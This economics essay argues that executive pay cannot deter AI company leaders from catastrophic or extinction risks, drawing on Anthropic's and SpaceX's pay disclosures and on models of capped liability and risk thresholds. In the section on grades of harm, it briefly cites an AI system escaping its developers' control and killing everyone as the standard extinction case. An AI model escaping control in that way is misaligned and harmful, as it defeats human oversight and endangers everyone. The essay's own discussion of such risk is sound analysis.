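# Why executive pay cannot price catastrophic or extinction-level AI outcomes

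## How AI company chiefs are paid and how pay is supposed to restrain them

Executive pay is the salary, stock and other rewards that a company gives the people who run it. Boards and regulators also use it as a restraint, on the theory that executives who stand to lose money when things go wrong will take more care. The argument that this restraint fails for the worst things an AI company could do has five premises. (1) Pay influences executives by changing how much they personally stand to gain or lose. (2) Executives can lose no more pay and wealth than they have or expect to receive, but the harm to everyone else has no such limit. (3) Companies hold pay back for a few years, and some of the harm from an AI system may take longer to appear. (4) Cancelling or recovering pay requires a working company, court and currency, and the worst disasters would leave none of them. (5) Rewarding safety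 in advance requires a reliable measure of catastrophic risk, and nobody has one. If all five are true, pay cannot price catastrophic or extinction-level outcomes, meaning it cannot make executives' expected personal loss from causing them large enough that they decide as they would if they counted all the harm to others.

Someone can accept all of that and still think AI executives are well restrained, because they also care about their reputation, fear prison or believe in their company's mission. Those objections need separate answers. The five premises depend largely on how pay contracts work. Most of the evidence comes from banking, where regulators began to write detailed rules for bonuses after the 2008 financial crisis, but AI companies pay their chiefs rather differently from banks.

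### The vocabulary of pay

A share is a slice of ownership, so someone who holds one of a company's hundred shares owns 1% of the company. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. An executive with an option to buy at $50 makes $33 if the share trades at $83, and nothing if it trades at $50 or less. A fall from $50 to $5 wipes out nine tenths of the company's value but costs the option holder nothing more, so options can make a gamble look attractive. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to hand over a share on a later date if the employee meets certain conditions. At a share price of $83, a hundred units become shares worth $8,300.

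Vesting is when promised shares or options become the executive's own. If an award of 1,600 units vests in equal quarterly parts over four years, an executive who resigns after one year keeps 400 and loses the other 1,200.

Deferral means holding back pay for a set period, during which the company can reduce or cancel it. A bank might award a trader $1 million for this year's work, pay $400,000 now and hold back $600,000 for three years. Forfeiture, which bankers also call malus, means cancelling pay that the company has promised but not yet handed over. If the bank discovers in the second year that the trader hid losses, it can keep the $600,000. Clawback means recovering money already paid. Here the bank would ask the trader to return the first $400,000, which the trader may already have spent.

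Vesting and deferral both delay an executive's pay, but for different reasons. A vesting schedule whose only condition is continued employment gives the executive a reason to stay. Deferral protects the company from paying for a decision that later proves bad, but only if the contract lets the board cancel the pay for that reason.

### Pay at Anthropic and SpaceX

Two companies that build frontier AI models, Anthropic and SpaceX, went public in the United States in 2026 and so had to disclose what they pay their leaders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI, which PitchBook (2026) describes as a SpaceX division.

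Anthropic's seven co-founders own nearly identical stakes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, worked through the ownership table in the company's filing and found holdings of between 231.8 million and 244.2 million shares, about 1.4% of the company each and roughly 10% together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, came sixth of the seven with 240.6 million, just behind his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Each founder then sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for some $280 million in cash, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Each kept about 237 million shares, worth around $19 billion at the closing price on 24 November. The founders can sell another 29% of their shares about 180 days after the debut. (They have also pledged, without legally binding themselves,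 to give 80% of their stakes away.)

The Amodeis' annual pay looks ordinary next to these sums. Dario Amodei received $17,958,298 for 2025, according to the filing reported in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). That included $654,167 in salary and $4.0 million in "other compensation", mostly the cost of personal security, which leaves about $13.3 million in stock and options. Daniela Amodei's total was $16.4 million. *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (Reuters, 2026) placed Dario Amodei's pay above that of the heads of Alphabet and Amazon and below that of the heads of Oracle and Nvidia, in a year when S&P 500 chief executives averaged $22.8 million.

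The 2026 awards are larger. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that Anthropic gave each of the two Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million RSUs in February, then another 537,000 RSUs in July, when it also raised their salaries to $1.4 million each. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years after the public offering, if the holder stays at the company. Gerut valued each sibling's 2026 grants at about $505 million if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion. At that valuation, the 2025 stock and options, which the filing values at about $13 million, would be worth about $330 million, so the official pay tables are a poor guide to what the awards may be worth.

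Even so, the awards are a small part of what a founder has at stake, and almost all of the incentive comes from stock the founder already holds. Each Amodei received RSUs in 2026 for about 2.9 million shares, worth roughly $240 million at the 24 November price, or a little over 1% of a $19 billion holding. Forfeiture applies only to promised pay, so a board that cancelled all of those units would leave the other 99% untouched. A 1% change in the share price changes each founder's wealth by about $190 million, which is more than 130 years of salary at the new rate.

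In January and March 2026 SpaceX granted Musk, its chief executive, two awards totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares. Both depend on SpaceX's market value, with a top target of $7.5 trillion. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres somewhere other than Earth. Beyond the targets, Gerut (2026) noted in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion ‘Mars-shot’ pay at SpaceX*, the awards require only that Musk stay employed at the company, and they have no deadline. SpaceX itself calls the Mars and data-centre goals "improbable". The shares carry ten votes each, and Musk can cast those votes before meeting any target. In June Gerut valued the awards at $175 billion, equal to 1.3 billion shares at the planned offering price of $135, and said they could be worth up to $1.1 trillion; Gerut's October article gave $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets the goals.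 Musk's whole stake, part of which has not yet vested, was 48.4% of the company and worth nearly $907 billion in August, according to Chowdhury (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*.

An award tied to a market-value target works much like an option. It pays nothing below the target, whether SpaceX has stopped growing or collapsed. Because the award has no deadline, a failed gamble may only delay Musk's payout, provided the company survives.

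None of the conditions reported in these accounts concerns safety. At Anthropic they are continued employment and the public offering; at SpaceX they are continued employment, market value, Mars and off-world data centres. The award agreements could contain further terms, such as a power to cancel unvested stock for misconduct, and press reports that mention no safety condition are weaker evidence than a pay table that lists none. But Reuters and Gerut were both writing about pay, and a safety condition on the stock of Anthropic's chief executive would have been an obvious thing to report. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, holds no equity in it, so this pattern does not apply to him.

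### The remedies on offer

Proposals to change executive pay try to alter different parts of the executive's calculation. Longer deferral extends the executive's time horizon. Suppose a board withholds half of an executive's stock for ten years and can cancel it if a model the executive released causes serious harm in that time. The executive then has a reason, absent under quarterly vesting, to consider harm that might occur in the ninth year.

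Clawback clauses let a company recover pay from executives who cash out before the harm appears. They matter most where people can sell stock early, as Anthropic's founders did. But an ordinary clause probably would not reach the $280 million each founder received, because it covers pay and the founders sold stock they owned. To recover that money, the company would need a separate agreement with each founder as a shareholder.

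A safety bonus rewards the cautious choice directly. The board picks a measure, such as the number of serious incidents or the result of an outside audit, and pays more when the result is good. Some companies already include safety or AI measures in their bonus plans. The aim is to change the many routine decisions in which a manager chooses between another week of testing and an earlier launch.

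Debt-like pay is meant to discourage executives from gambling with the company. Like a bondholder, an executive paid this way receives a fixed sum if the company stays solvent, and less or nothing if it fails. Suppose a company worth $100 million owes its lenders $80 million, so its shares are worth $20 million. Its chief can take a gamble that leaves the company worth either $160 million or $20 million, with equal chances. The gamble lowers the company's value to $90 million on average, but it benefits the shareholders, who end up with either $80 million or nothing, an average of $40 million and double what they had. The lenders get $80 million if the gamble succeeds and $20 million if it fails, so their claim falls from $80 million to an average of $50 million. An executive paid in shares would therefore accept the gamble, while one paid in debt would refuse it. An executive who holds a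 tenth of the shares and a tenth of the debt would also refuse, because the combined holding would fall from $10 million to an average of $9 million.

The example shows how debt-like pay can correct the way an executive weighs the risk of the company's ruin. But the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company unless someone makes the company pay for it.

A fixed cash salary, unlike equity, does not rise when a model ships or fall when a launch slips. People usually suggest cash pay for the staff who judge whether a model is safe to build or release, since an evaluator with $2 million of company stock loses money when a warning stops a product. The strongest objection is that this visible loss makes the warning believable, and that colleagues may listen more readily to someone who shares their stake than to a salaried outsider. Supporters of cash reply that a company ought to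 act on the estimate of risk whether or not the person who made it lost money. The expense to the company need not be an obstacle, because few people do this work. A variant would keep the equity but let it pay out only if AI turns out to be both safe and enormously beneficial to the world. Switching the annual award to cash would barely change the incentives of a founder who already holds 237 million shares.

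Any remedy also needs someone with the power to impose it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects the majority of the board, while the founders together cast 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Such a board could, at least in principle, rewrite the founders' future awards against their wishes. SpaceX, by contrast, told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would control the election of the board. SpaceX shareholders would also struggle to force a change through the courts. The company has its legal home in Texas, and Gerut pointed out that a shareholder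 there needs 3% of the company to bring a claim. At the $1.8 trillion valuation projected before the offering, that is about $54 billion of stock.

### Pricing and the three grades of harm

Executive pay can price an outcome even if the executive loses less than the public does. Suppose a company expects to gain G from releasing a product that has probability p of doing harm H to other people. If the company must pay for the harm in full, its expected profit is G − pH. An executive who owns a fraction s of the company expects s(G − pH). This has the same sign as G − pH however small s is, so the executive wants to release the product exactly when the gain exceeds the expected harm.

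Suppose a release would gain the company $60 million but has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so the release is a mistake. If courts make the company pay for the damage, a founder who owns 1.4% of the company would expect to gain $840,000 and lose $1.4 million, and would call off the release. Ordinary stock then makes the founder account for the harm without any special pay clause.

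That result holds for payable harm, meaning harm that the company and its executives could compensate in full. For example, a coding agent might delete the records of several thousand business customers and cost them $1 billion. The argument against pay is weak here because the company can afford the damages, the courts are functioning, and the executive's stake falls in proportion. Pay can still fail as a restraint if the executive sells before the damage comes to light, or if the victims cannot prove who caused it. Deferral and clawback are sensible answers to the first problem.

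A catastrophe beyond the company's means is one whose harm exceeds the company's whole value but leaves courts and markets working. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen and the resulting pandemic cost the world $10 trillion, Anthropic's entire value, about $1.5 trillion on 24 November, would cover 15% of the cost. Once H is larger than the company's value V, shareholders can lose only V, so the executive compares G with pV, and a pandemic ten times worse would weigh no more in the decision. The argument is strong for this grade of catastrophe but incomplete, because a board or a court could still cancel awards, seize assets or send someone to prison. The executive would have reason to fear these penalties, but they are too small.

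Extinction or collapse means harm that leaves no courts, claimants or working money. The standard example is an AI system that escapes its developers' control and kills everyone or destroys the institutions people depend on. The argument that pay cannot price catastrophe applies fully here, whatever the contract's terms. An executive who expects to die in the disaster already has the same reason to avoid it as anyone else, and a clause that would also cancel their stock adds nothing to that reason. Doubling the amount at risk, or withholding it for thirty years instead of three, would not help, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty.

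## What a chief executive stands to lose, compared with everyone else

A penalty restrains an executive only if it is large enough relative to the reward for going ahead. Suppose an executive who is deciding whether to release a model gains G if the release goes well and loses K if it ends in disaster, which happens with probability q. The executive gains on average from going ahead when (1 − q)G is greater than qK, which means q is less than G/(G + K). That fraction is the executive's risk threshold, the highest probability of disaster at which the release still looks worthwhile.

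### A worked example

For an executive who would gain $5 billion from a successful release and lose $25 billion in a disaster, the threshold is 5/30, or 16.7%. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative, but they are plausible. Each Anthropic founder held about $19 billion of stock in November 2026, and someone with $25 billion of stock would gain $5 billion if the price rose by a fifth.

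If a successful release is worth $1 trillion to the world and the disaster is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, society's break-even probability of disaster is 1/11, or about 9.1%. At a 10% probability, the executive expects to gain $2 billion, while society's expected loss is $100 billion. Any release with a risk between 9.1% and 16.7% has a positive expected value for the executive and a negative one for society.

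Extinction makes that gap far wider. If 8.2 billion lives are valued at $1 million each, the loss is $8,200 trillion and society's threshold is about 0.012%, or roughly one in 8,200. $1 million is a low value for a life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used $10 million, the value implied if an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. These figures exclude people not yet born.

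The table varies the assumptions about society. Its last two columns give the increase in the penalty, or the cut in the gain, that would make the executive's threshold match society's.

| Society's gain | Society's loss | Society's threshold | Penalty needed if the executive gains $5bn | Gain allowed if the executive can lose $25bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $10tn | 9.1% | $50bn | $2.5bn |
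| $1tn | $100tn | 1.0% | $500bn | $250m |
| $1tn | 8.2bn lives at $1m each | 0.012% | $41tn | $3m |
| $1tn | 8.2bn lives at $10m each | 0.0012% | $410tn | $0.3m |
| $100tn | 8.2bn lives at $1m each | 1.2% | $410bn | $305m |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to K, so being richer does not make an executive more cautious. If a company's stock would rise by a fifth on success and become worthless in a disaster, the threshold is 16.7% for everyone who holds it, from an engineer with $2 million to Elon Musk with $907 billion. Granting an executive more stock raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the threshold does not change.

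The formula treats a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained, but most people are more cautious than that. Suppose the executive has $25 billion, would keep only $280 million after a disaster (about what each Anthropic founder took out in cash at the public offering), and values each doubling of wealth equally. The threshold then falls from 16.7% to 3.9%. That is stricter than society's 9.1% for the $10 trillion pandemic, so for catastrophes of that size an ordinary dislike of losing money could do much of what pay contracts are supposed to do. But 3.9% is still about 320 times society's threshold for extinction.

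Founders may not be so cautious. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and someone who plans to give money away has reason to value the twentieth billion nearly as much as the first. Founders may also misjudge the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence among the forces that push frontier AI companies to take too little care. An overconfident executive with a sensible limit on risk can still exceed it by mistaking a 20% risk for a 5% one.

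### Raising the penalty or cutting the gain

If each life is valued at $1 million, an executive will weigh extinction as society does only if the executive's loss is 8,200 times the gain. With a gain of $5 billion, the penalty would have to be $41 trillion, or 1,640 times everything the executive owns. Keeping the penalty at $25 billion would instead require reducing the gain to about $3 million, which for a founder with 237 million shares is a rise of little more than one cent a share.

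In the formula, halving the gain has exactly the same effect as doubling the loss. But a board could in principle cut the gain a thousandfold, while no contract can double the loss of someone who already stands to lose everything. Reducing the gain can therefore have a larger effect than adding to the loss.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares liability and prize sharing in a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Its "suicide region" is the range of risks at which the leader deploys even though a planner who counted the harm to both sides would wait. In a winner-takes-all race, the region disappears if the leader is privately liable for all of that harm. Partial liability only narrows it, so a leader may still rationally deploy even when that liability is large. Sharing the prize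 weakens the reason to hurry because finishing second is then worth something.

One drawback of cutting the gain follows directly from the formula. An executive with $3 million to gain and $25 billion to lose will refuse any release with a risk above 0.012%. This rules out a release with a 1% chance of the $10 trillion pandemic, even though that release is worth $890 billion to society on average. A cap strict enough for extinction is far too strict for smaller disasters, so the board would have to know in advance which kind of disaster it was facing.

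Capping earnings can also hurt the company. The legal scholar Gad Weiss examined OpenAI's cap on what its investors and employees could earn in a paper for the European Corporate Governance Institute. He argued that caps make it harder to compete for talent and have little effect on investors such as big technology companies, which often want something other than a financial return. Caps can even weaken shareholders' reason to support safety work. Shareholders normally support it because it protects the company's value from lawsuits, scandal and hostile regulation, but capped shareholders gain less from that value.

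This last point is sound for harm a company can pay for, where safety and company value go together. It is weaker for extinction, because the shareholder's interest in safety was already far too small. The hiring problem may also be milder at frontier companies than elsewhere. Weiss thought the costs would fall hardest on startups without the talent and star power of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Paying the executive entirely in cash removes both the gain and the loss. That may be better for someone who holds no shares than a 16.7% threshold, but the decision then depends on whatever else the executive cares about.

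### Gambling with other people's money

Economists worked out the theory of capped losses long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $30,000 or $100,000, and so has no more reason to avoid causing the larger harm than the smaller one.

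The earlier comparison of G with pV, for shareholders whose company cannot pay for all the harm, is a case of this. Shavell adds the cost of precautions, x. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds x + py, although the activity is worth having only when the benefit exceeds x + pH. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million, but the utility's expected penalty is only $1 million, so it will build the plant for any benefit above $1 million plus the cost of its precautions.

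The cap also weakens the reason to take care once the plant is running, though the effect depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability the injurer pays whenever an accident happens, and under negligence the injurer pays only after failing to take proper care. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%, and the injurer has $15 million. Under strict liability the precaution saves the injurer 5% of $15 million, or $750,000, which is not worth $1 million. Under negligence it removes the whole expected penalty, 10% of $15 million or $1.5 million, so the injurer takes it.

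A board could copy the negligence rule by cancelling an executive's pay only when the executive had skipped agreed precautions. With the same $25 billion at stake, the executive would then take more care, but only up to a limit. The executive would never give up more for a precaution than the expected penalty it avoids, which is $2.5 billion at a 10% risk of disaster. The board would also have to know which precautions are good enough, and that is harder to judge for a new AI model than for a chemical plant.

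Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, described the conflict between owners and lenders that debt-like pay is meant to correct. They observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in only $10,000, because the owner would be like someone playing poker with borrowed money and only a small stake of their own.

Lenders who expect this can refuse the loan, charge more for it or write conditions into the contract. The public has no such protection against an AI company. A person who might die in a pandemic that began with an AI model is in much the same position as Jensen and Meckling's lender, but never agreed to the risk and isn't paid for bearing it.

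Stock options make risky plans more tempting. Suppose a share trades at $83 and an executive has an option to buy it at $83. A safe plan leaves the price where it is, while a risky plan sends it to $133 or $33 with equal chances. A shareholder gets $83 on average either way, but the option is worth nothing under the safe plan and an average of $25 under the risky one. If the bad outcome is $13 instead of $33, the shareholder's average drops to $73, while the option holder still averages $25. An option holder therefore gains from wider price swings, and can gain even when the average price falls.

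Jensen and Meckling valued the shares of an indebted company as a kind of option. The same reasoning applies to a company that can cause more harm than it can pay for. An AI company worth $1.5 trillion might have to choose between two models, one with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and the other with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion in both cases. The company would pay for all of the smaller disaster, at an expected cost of $100 billion, but it could pay at most $1.5 trillion towards the larger one, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion. Its shareholders therefore have a strong reason to prefer the tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. An executive who held ordinary shares and no options would have the same preference.

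### The executive dies too

The injurer in Shavell's model survives the accident, but in an extinction the executive would die along with their family and everyone else. The executive therefore seems to have more than $25 billion to lose.

People put finite prices on small chances of death all the time, such as when they take a dangerous job or skip a medical test. Suppose the executive would want $1 billion to accept an extra 1% chance of dying. That implies a K of about $100 billion and a threshold of 4.8%. An executive who wanted $10 billion would have a K of $1 trillion and a threshold of 0.5%. To reach society's threshold of 0.012%, the executive would have to refuse anything less than $410 billion for that 1% chance, about sixteen times everything the executive owns. So fear of death restrains the executive, probably more than any pay clause could, but by this estimate the threshold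 is still far too high.

Fear of death does not deter the executive enough, partly because the executive's own death is one of 8.2 billion, or about 0.00000001% of the lives lost. The other reason is that the executive has far more to gain than everyone else. If the $1 trillion benefit were spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $122 for risking their life. The executive receives $5 billion for the same risk, and if that were only $122, fear of death would be enough to deter them.

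A purely selfish person also has no reason to fear extinction more than dying alone. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a person who faces a yearly chance m of dying alone and a yearly chance M of dying along with everyone else. If the person is purely selfish, only their chance of living another year matters, which is (1 − m)(1 − M), so the two risks count equally. The distinction matters only when people care about their descendants. A family whose births replace its deaths can survive any number of individual deaths, so its survival depends only on M.

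Growiec and Prettner also concluded that a higher risk of extinction makes people value the future less, because they are less likely to see it, and so gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction. The effect matters most for slow investments, such as safety research that pays off in twenty years. It matters less for a launch that might kill everyone next month, because people discount little over a month.

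Competition can weaken fear of death as a deterrent much more directly. Suppose the executive believes that if the company holds back, a rival will release something with a 10% chance of killing everyone. If r is this risk from holding back, the executive's threshold becomes (G + rK)/(G + K). For the executive who values survival at $1 trillion, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 10.4%. That executive may be terrified of extinction and still go ahead, believing the risk of dying is about the same either way. Changing one executive's pay would hardly help, because the 10% risk comes from the rival.

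### How much extinction risk a selfish person might accept

The benefits so far have been ordinary amounts of money. Some people expect far more from AI, including rapid economic growth and much longer lives, and economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking for such gains.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to run it. The risk figure is hypothetical. How long society should run the AI depends on the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States today this ratio is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. The ratio rises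 as people get richer, since they have more to live for and need another dollar less. Society should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10.

How long the ratio takes to reach 10 depends on risk aversion, which economists measure with γ (gamma). At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the cumulative chance of extinction by then is about one in three. At γ = 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, so society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of having been wiped out. At γ = 3, the accepted risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all, even at γ = 1.

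In the second model, society takes a one-time risk of immediate extinction in return for 10% growth instead of 2%. The highest risk worth accepting is 35% when γ is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The highest risk worth accepting rises to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when it is 3. Longer life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does, so even cautious people will accept a large risk of extinction in return for it.

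Jones models a planner who counts everyone equally. Because each person takes the same gamble for the same reward, population size cancels out, and the planner makes the same choice as a selfish person of average means. Jones noted that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. At γ = 2, someone who consumes 100 times the American average has a ratio of about 700, and should refuse 10% growth unless the yearly risk is below about 0.014%. That supports the idea that fear of death restrains executives. But if the reward is a longer life, wealth hardly matters. Under Jones's formula for halved death rates, the highest acceptable risk is still 25% for a person so rich that more money is worthless to them.

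These results depend heavily on their inputs, as Jones stressed. At γ = 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking in the second model in return for unlimited consumption, which Jones found unappealing. The models also leave out spending on safety, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) partly addresses. There, a planner with the same low risk aversion would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. So someone who would accept a large risk rather than go without AI may still be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it. The executive in the worked example would pay at most $3 billion to remove a 10% risk, whereas society would pay up to $820 trillion.

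The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached much higher figures by considering only the interests of people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumed that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching at once lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 remaining, the limit would be 33%.

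Bostrom then accounted for the fact that most people care more about next year than about a year ten centuries away. Discounting the future at 3% a year brings the 97% down to about 44%. He also considered that safety may improve with time, which often makes it sensible to launch later. In his basic timing model, a person who wants to live as long as possible should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With 40 years left to live and a risk that shrinks by 10% a year, this person launches when the risk is about 19%.

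The same formula shows why an individual has reason to launch sooner than humanity does, since a person will die within a few decades anyway and the species probably will not. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes, and a successful launch would remove that risk. A planner who cared only about the survival of the species would wait until the risk of launching had fallen to about 0.9%. Binder (2021) likewise concluded in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

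It is less clear how far this applies to a chief executive. Bostrom pointed out that comfortable people have more to lose than the old, the sick and the poor, and should be willing to wait longer. A healthy, middle-aged billionaire is in the comfortable group. But Bostrom also observed that some people have private reasons to hurry, such as profit, influence and glory, and the head of an AI company may have all three.

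The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and called that position abhorrent. In the paper's online discussion, one commenter objected that the calculation assumes away almost all of the moral and practical problems. A sum of life-years also leaves out that people care whether their children survive and whether the world goes on. It gives the same answer for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people. Jones acknowledged the same feature in *The A.I. Dilemma* and thought many people would want to be more cautious about extinction.

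Bostrom conceded much of this. He acknowledged in the paper that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. He also said there that he was not recommending any particular policy. In a preface to the forum version, he added that the analysis leaves out important considerations, including the view that gives weight to future generations.

These objections are strong if the question is what society should do. They are weaker as a defence of the idea that fear of death restrains executives, because both that idea and the calculations rest on self-interest. If concern for their children or humanity restrains executives, that is a different argument. Still, nobody has tested these models on actual executives, and their answers, which range from 2% to 97%, mostly reflect the modellers' assumptions. At most, the models support the claim that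 a selfish executive could reasonably accept an extinction risk of a few percent, and perhaps tens of percent in return for a much longer expected life.

The benefits expected from AI affect whose interests conflict. If AI would double everyone's lifespan, a selfish executive and everyone else alive might accept similar risks, and the main conflict would be with people not yet born. If a release offers only a better product and a higher share price, the executive's private gain puts their interests in conflict with nearly everyone else's.

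### The expected personal loss

So far the executive has lost the whole of K whenever disaster struck. In practice a disaster may come to light after the company has handed over the pay, and the company may then recover only part of it. Let D be the share of disasters that appear before the company releases the pay, and let C be the share of the pay that it recovers afterwards. Then:

expected personal loss = q × K × [D + (1 − D) × C]

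The company cancels all of the executive's pay if a disaster appears before the pay is released, but the executive loses only the fraction C if it appears later. Selling stock that a founder already owns has the same effect as the release of pay, because the founder keeps the money if the price later collapses.

The part in square brackets cannot exceed 1, so delay and failed recovery can only raise the executive's threshold above 16.7%. Suppose half of all disasters appear before the company releases the pay (D = 0.5), and the company recovers a fifth of the pay in the other half (C = 0.2). The bracket comes to 0.6, the $25 billion loss shrinks to $15 billion and the threshold rises to 25%. If only a fifth appear in time and the company recovers a tenth of the pay in the rest, the loss is $7 billion and the threshold is about 42%. These values are placeholders. D depends on how long companies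 hold pay back and how long AI disasters take to appear, and C depends on how well clawbacks work.

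## Why deferred pay is released before many risks appear

Deferring pay can restrain an executive only if the results of a decision appear before the company releases the pay. For example, an executive might launch a model after two weeks of safety testing instead of eight. The company holds back part of that year's pay for four years and can cancel it if the decision turns out badly in that time. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network in the fifth year, the company will already have released the pay.

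The board also has to be willing to cancel the pay of the person in charge, and banks have often not done this. *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper from Britain's two main bank regulators, the PRA and FCA, examined incidents after which a bank cancelled some employees' deferred pay. In 80% of them, no senior manager lost any pay.

### How long it is worth waiting

Most people would rather have $1 million now than in ten years, so a company that pays later has to promise more. According to *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021), the company should keep waiting only while what it learns about whether the executive acted well is worth the extra expense.

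The discussion paper that Inderst and Opp (2019) circulated earlier under the same title contains a simple case. An executive can be careful or careless, and being careful costs the executive an amount c. The company cannot see which the executive chose, but it can see failures. It promises a bonus at time t if nothing has failed by then. The useful measure of what the company has learned is

I(t) = 1 − (chance of no failure by t if careless) / (chance of no failure by t if careful)

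If the bonus is worth B today to a careful executive, carelessness reduces that value by B × I(t), so the executive takes care when B × I(t) is at least c. I(t) starts at zero and never falls, because the company can always ignore later news. As I(t) rises, a smaller bonus is enough. But waiting also makes a given bonus more expensive to provide, because the executive discounts the future faster than the company does, by Δr a year. The cheapest single payment date is when the growth rate of I(t) has fallen to Δr.

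Suppose careful releases fail at a rate of 2% a year and careless ones at 12%, so I(t) = 1 − e^(−0.1t). Suppose also that care costs the executive $1 million and Δr is 5%. A bonus large enough to make the executive careful then costs the company least if it is paid after 11 years. It costs $2.6 million in today's money at that point, compared with $3.7 million if paid after four years and $3.1 million after 20.

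Competition for talent shortens the deferral period. If rival offers force the company to give the executive a package worth $5 million anyway, putting a fifth of it at risk is enough to deter carelessness, and I(t) reaches a fifth after 2.2 years. Waiting longer would cost money without improving the executive's behaviour.

If careful and careless releases fail at the same rate, waiting teaches the company nothing. For rare disasters, the rates are so close that waiting teaches it very little. Suppose carelessness adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe. After four years without one, I(t) is about 0.4%, so the bonus would have to be worth $250 million to justify $1 million of care. After 20 such years, the required bonus would still be about $50 million. A board that has seen no catastrophe for four years therefore has almost no idea whether its chief executive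 was careful or lucky. It could learn more from near misses, which are more frequent, provided they are a good guide to the risk of catastrophe.

### The waiting periods in bank pay rules

A 2013 EU directive, as it stood at the end of 2020, requires banks to hold back at least 40% of a bonus for at least four to five years, and at least 60% if the bonus is particularly large. For top managers at significant banks, the minimum is five years. Banks may release the money in stages, but no faster than in equal installments over the period.

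Britain first required bankers' bonuses to be deferred for at least three years. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards later recommended holding back a substantial part of pay for up to ten years. In 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) chose seven years for senior managers, partly because that was closer to the length of a business cycle. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority cited a 2012 Bank of England report that put the typical business cycle at five to seven years and credit cycles at eight to 30. They also cited payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover borrowers' loan repayments. Banks paid fines and compensation between 2011 and 2017 for misconduct that had begun at least a decade earlier.

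The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) has since cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers to four years, a year less than the regulators first proposed. The PRA and FCA's news release (2025) described this as a cut from eight years to four, because it also counted the period of up to a year for which senior bankers had to keep their shares after receiving them. The first instalment can now arrive after one year instead of three.

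Under the old rules, a bank that awarded a senior banker a £1 million bonus held back £600,000 and released nothing for three years. Three and a half years after the award, it could still cancel £480,000. Under the new rules, the bank holds back £468,000 and can release a quarter each year. If it does, only £117,000 is left to cancel after three and a half years.

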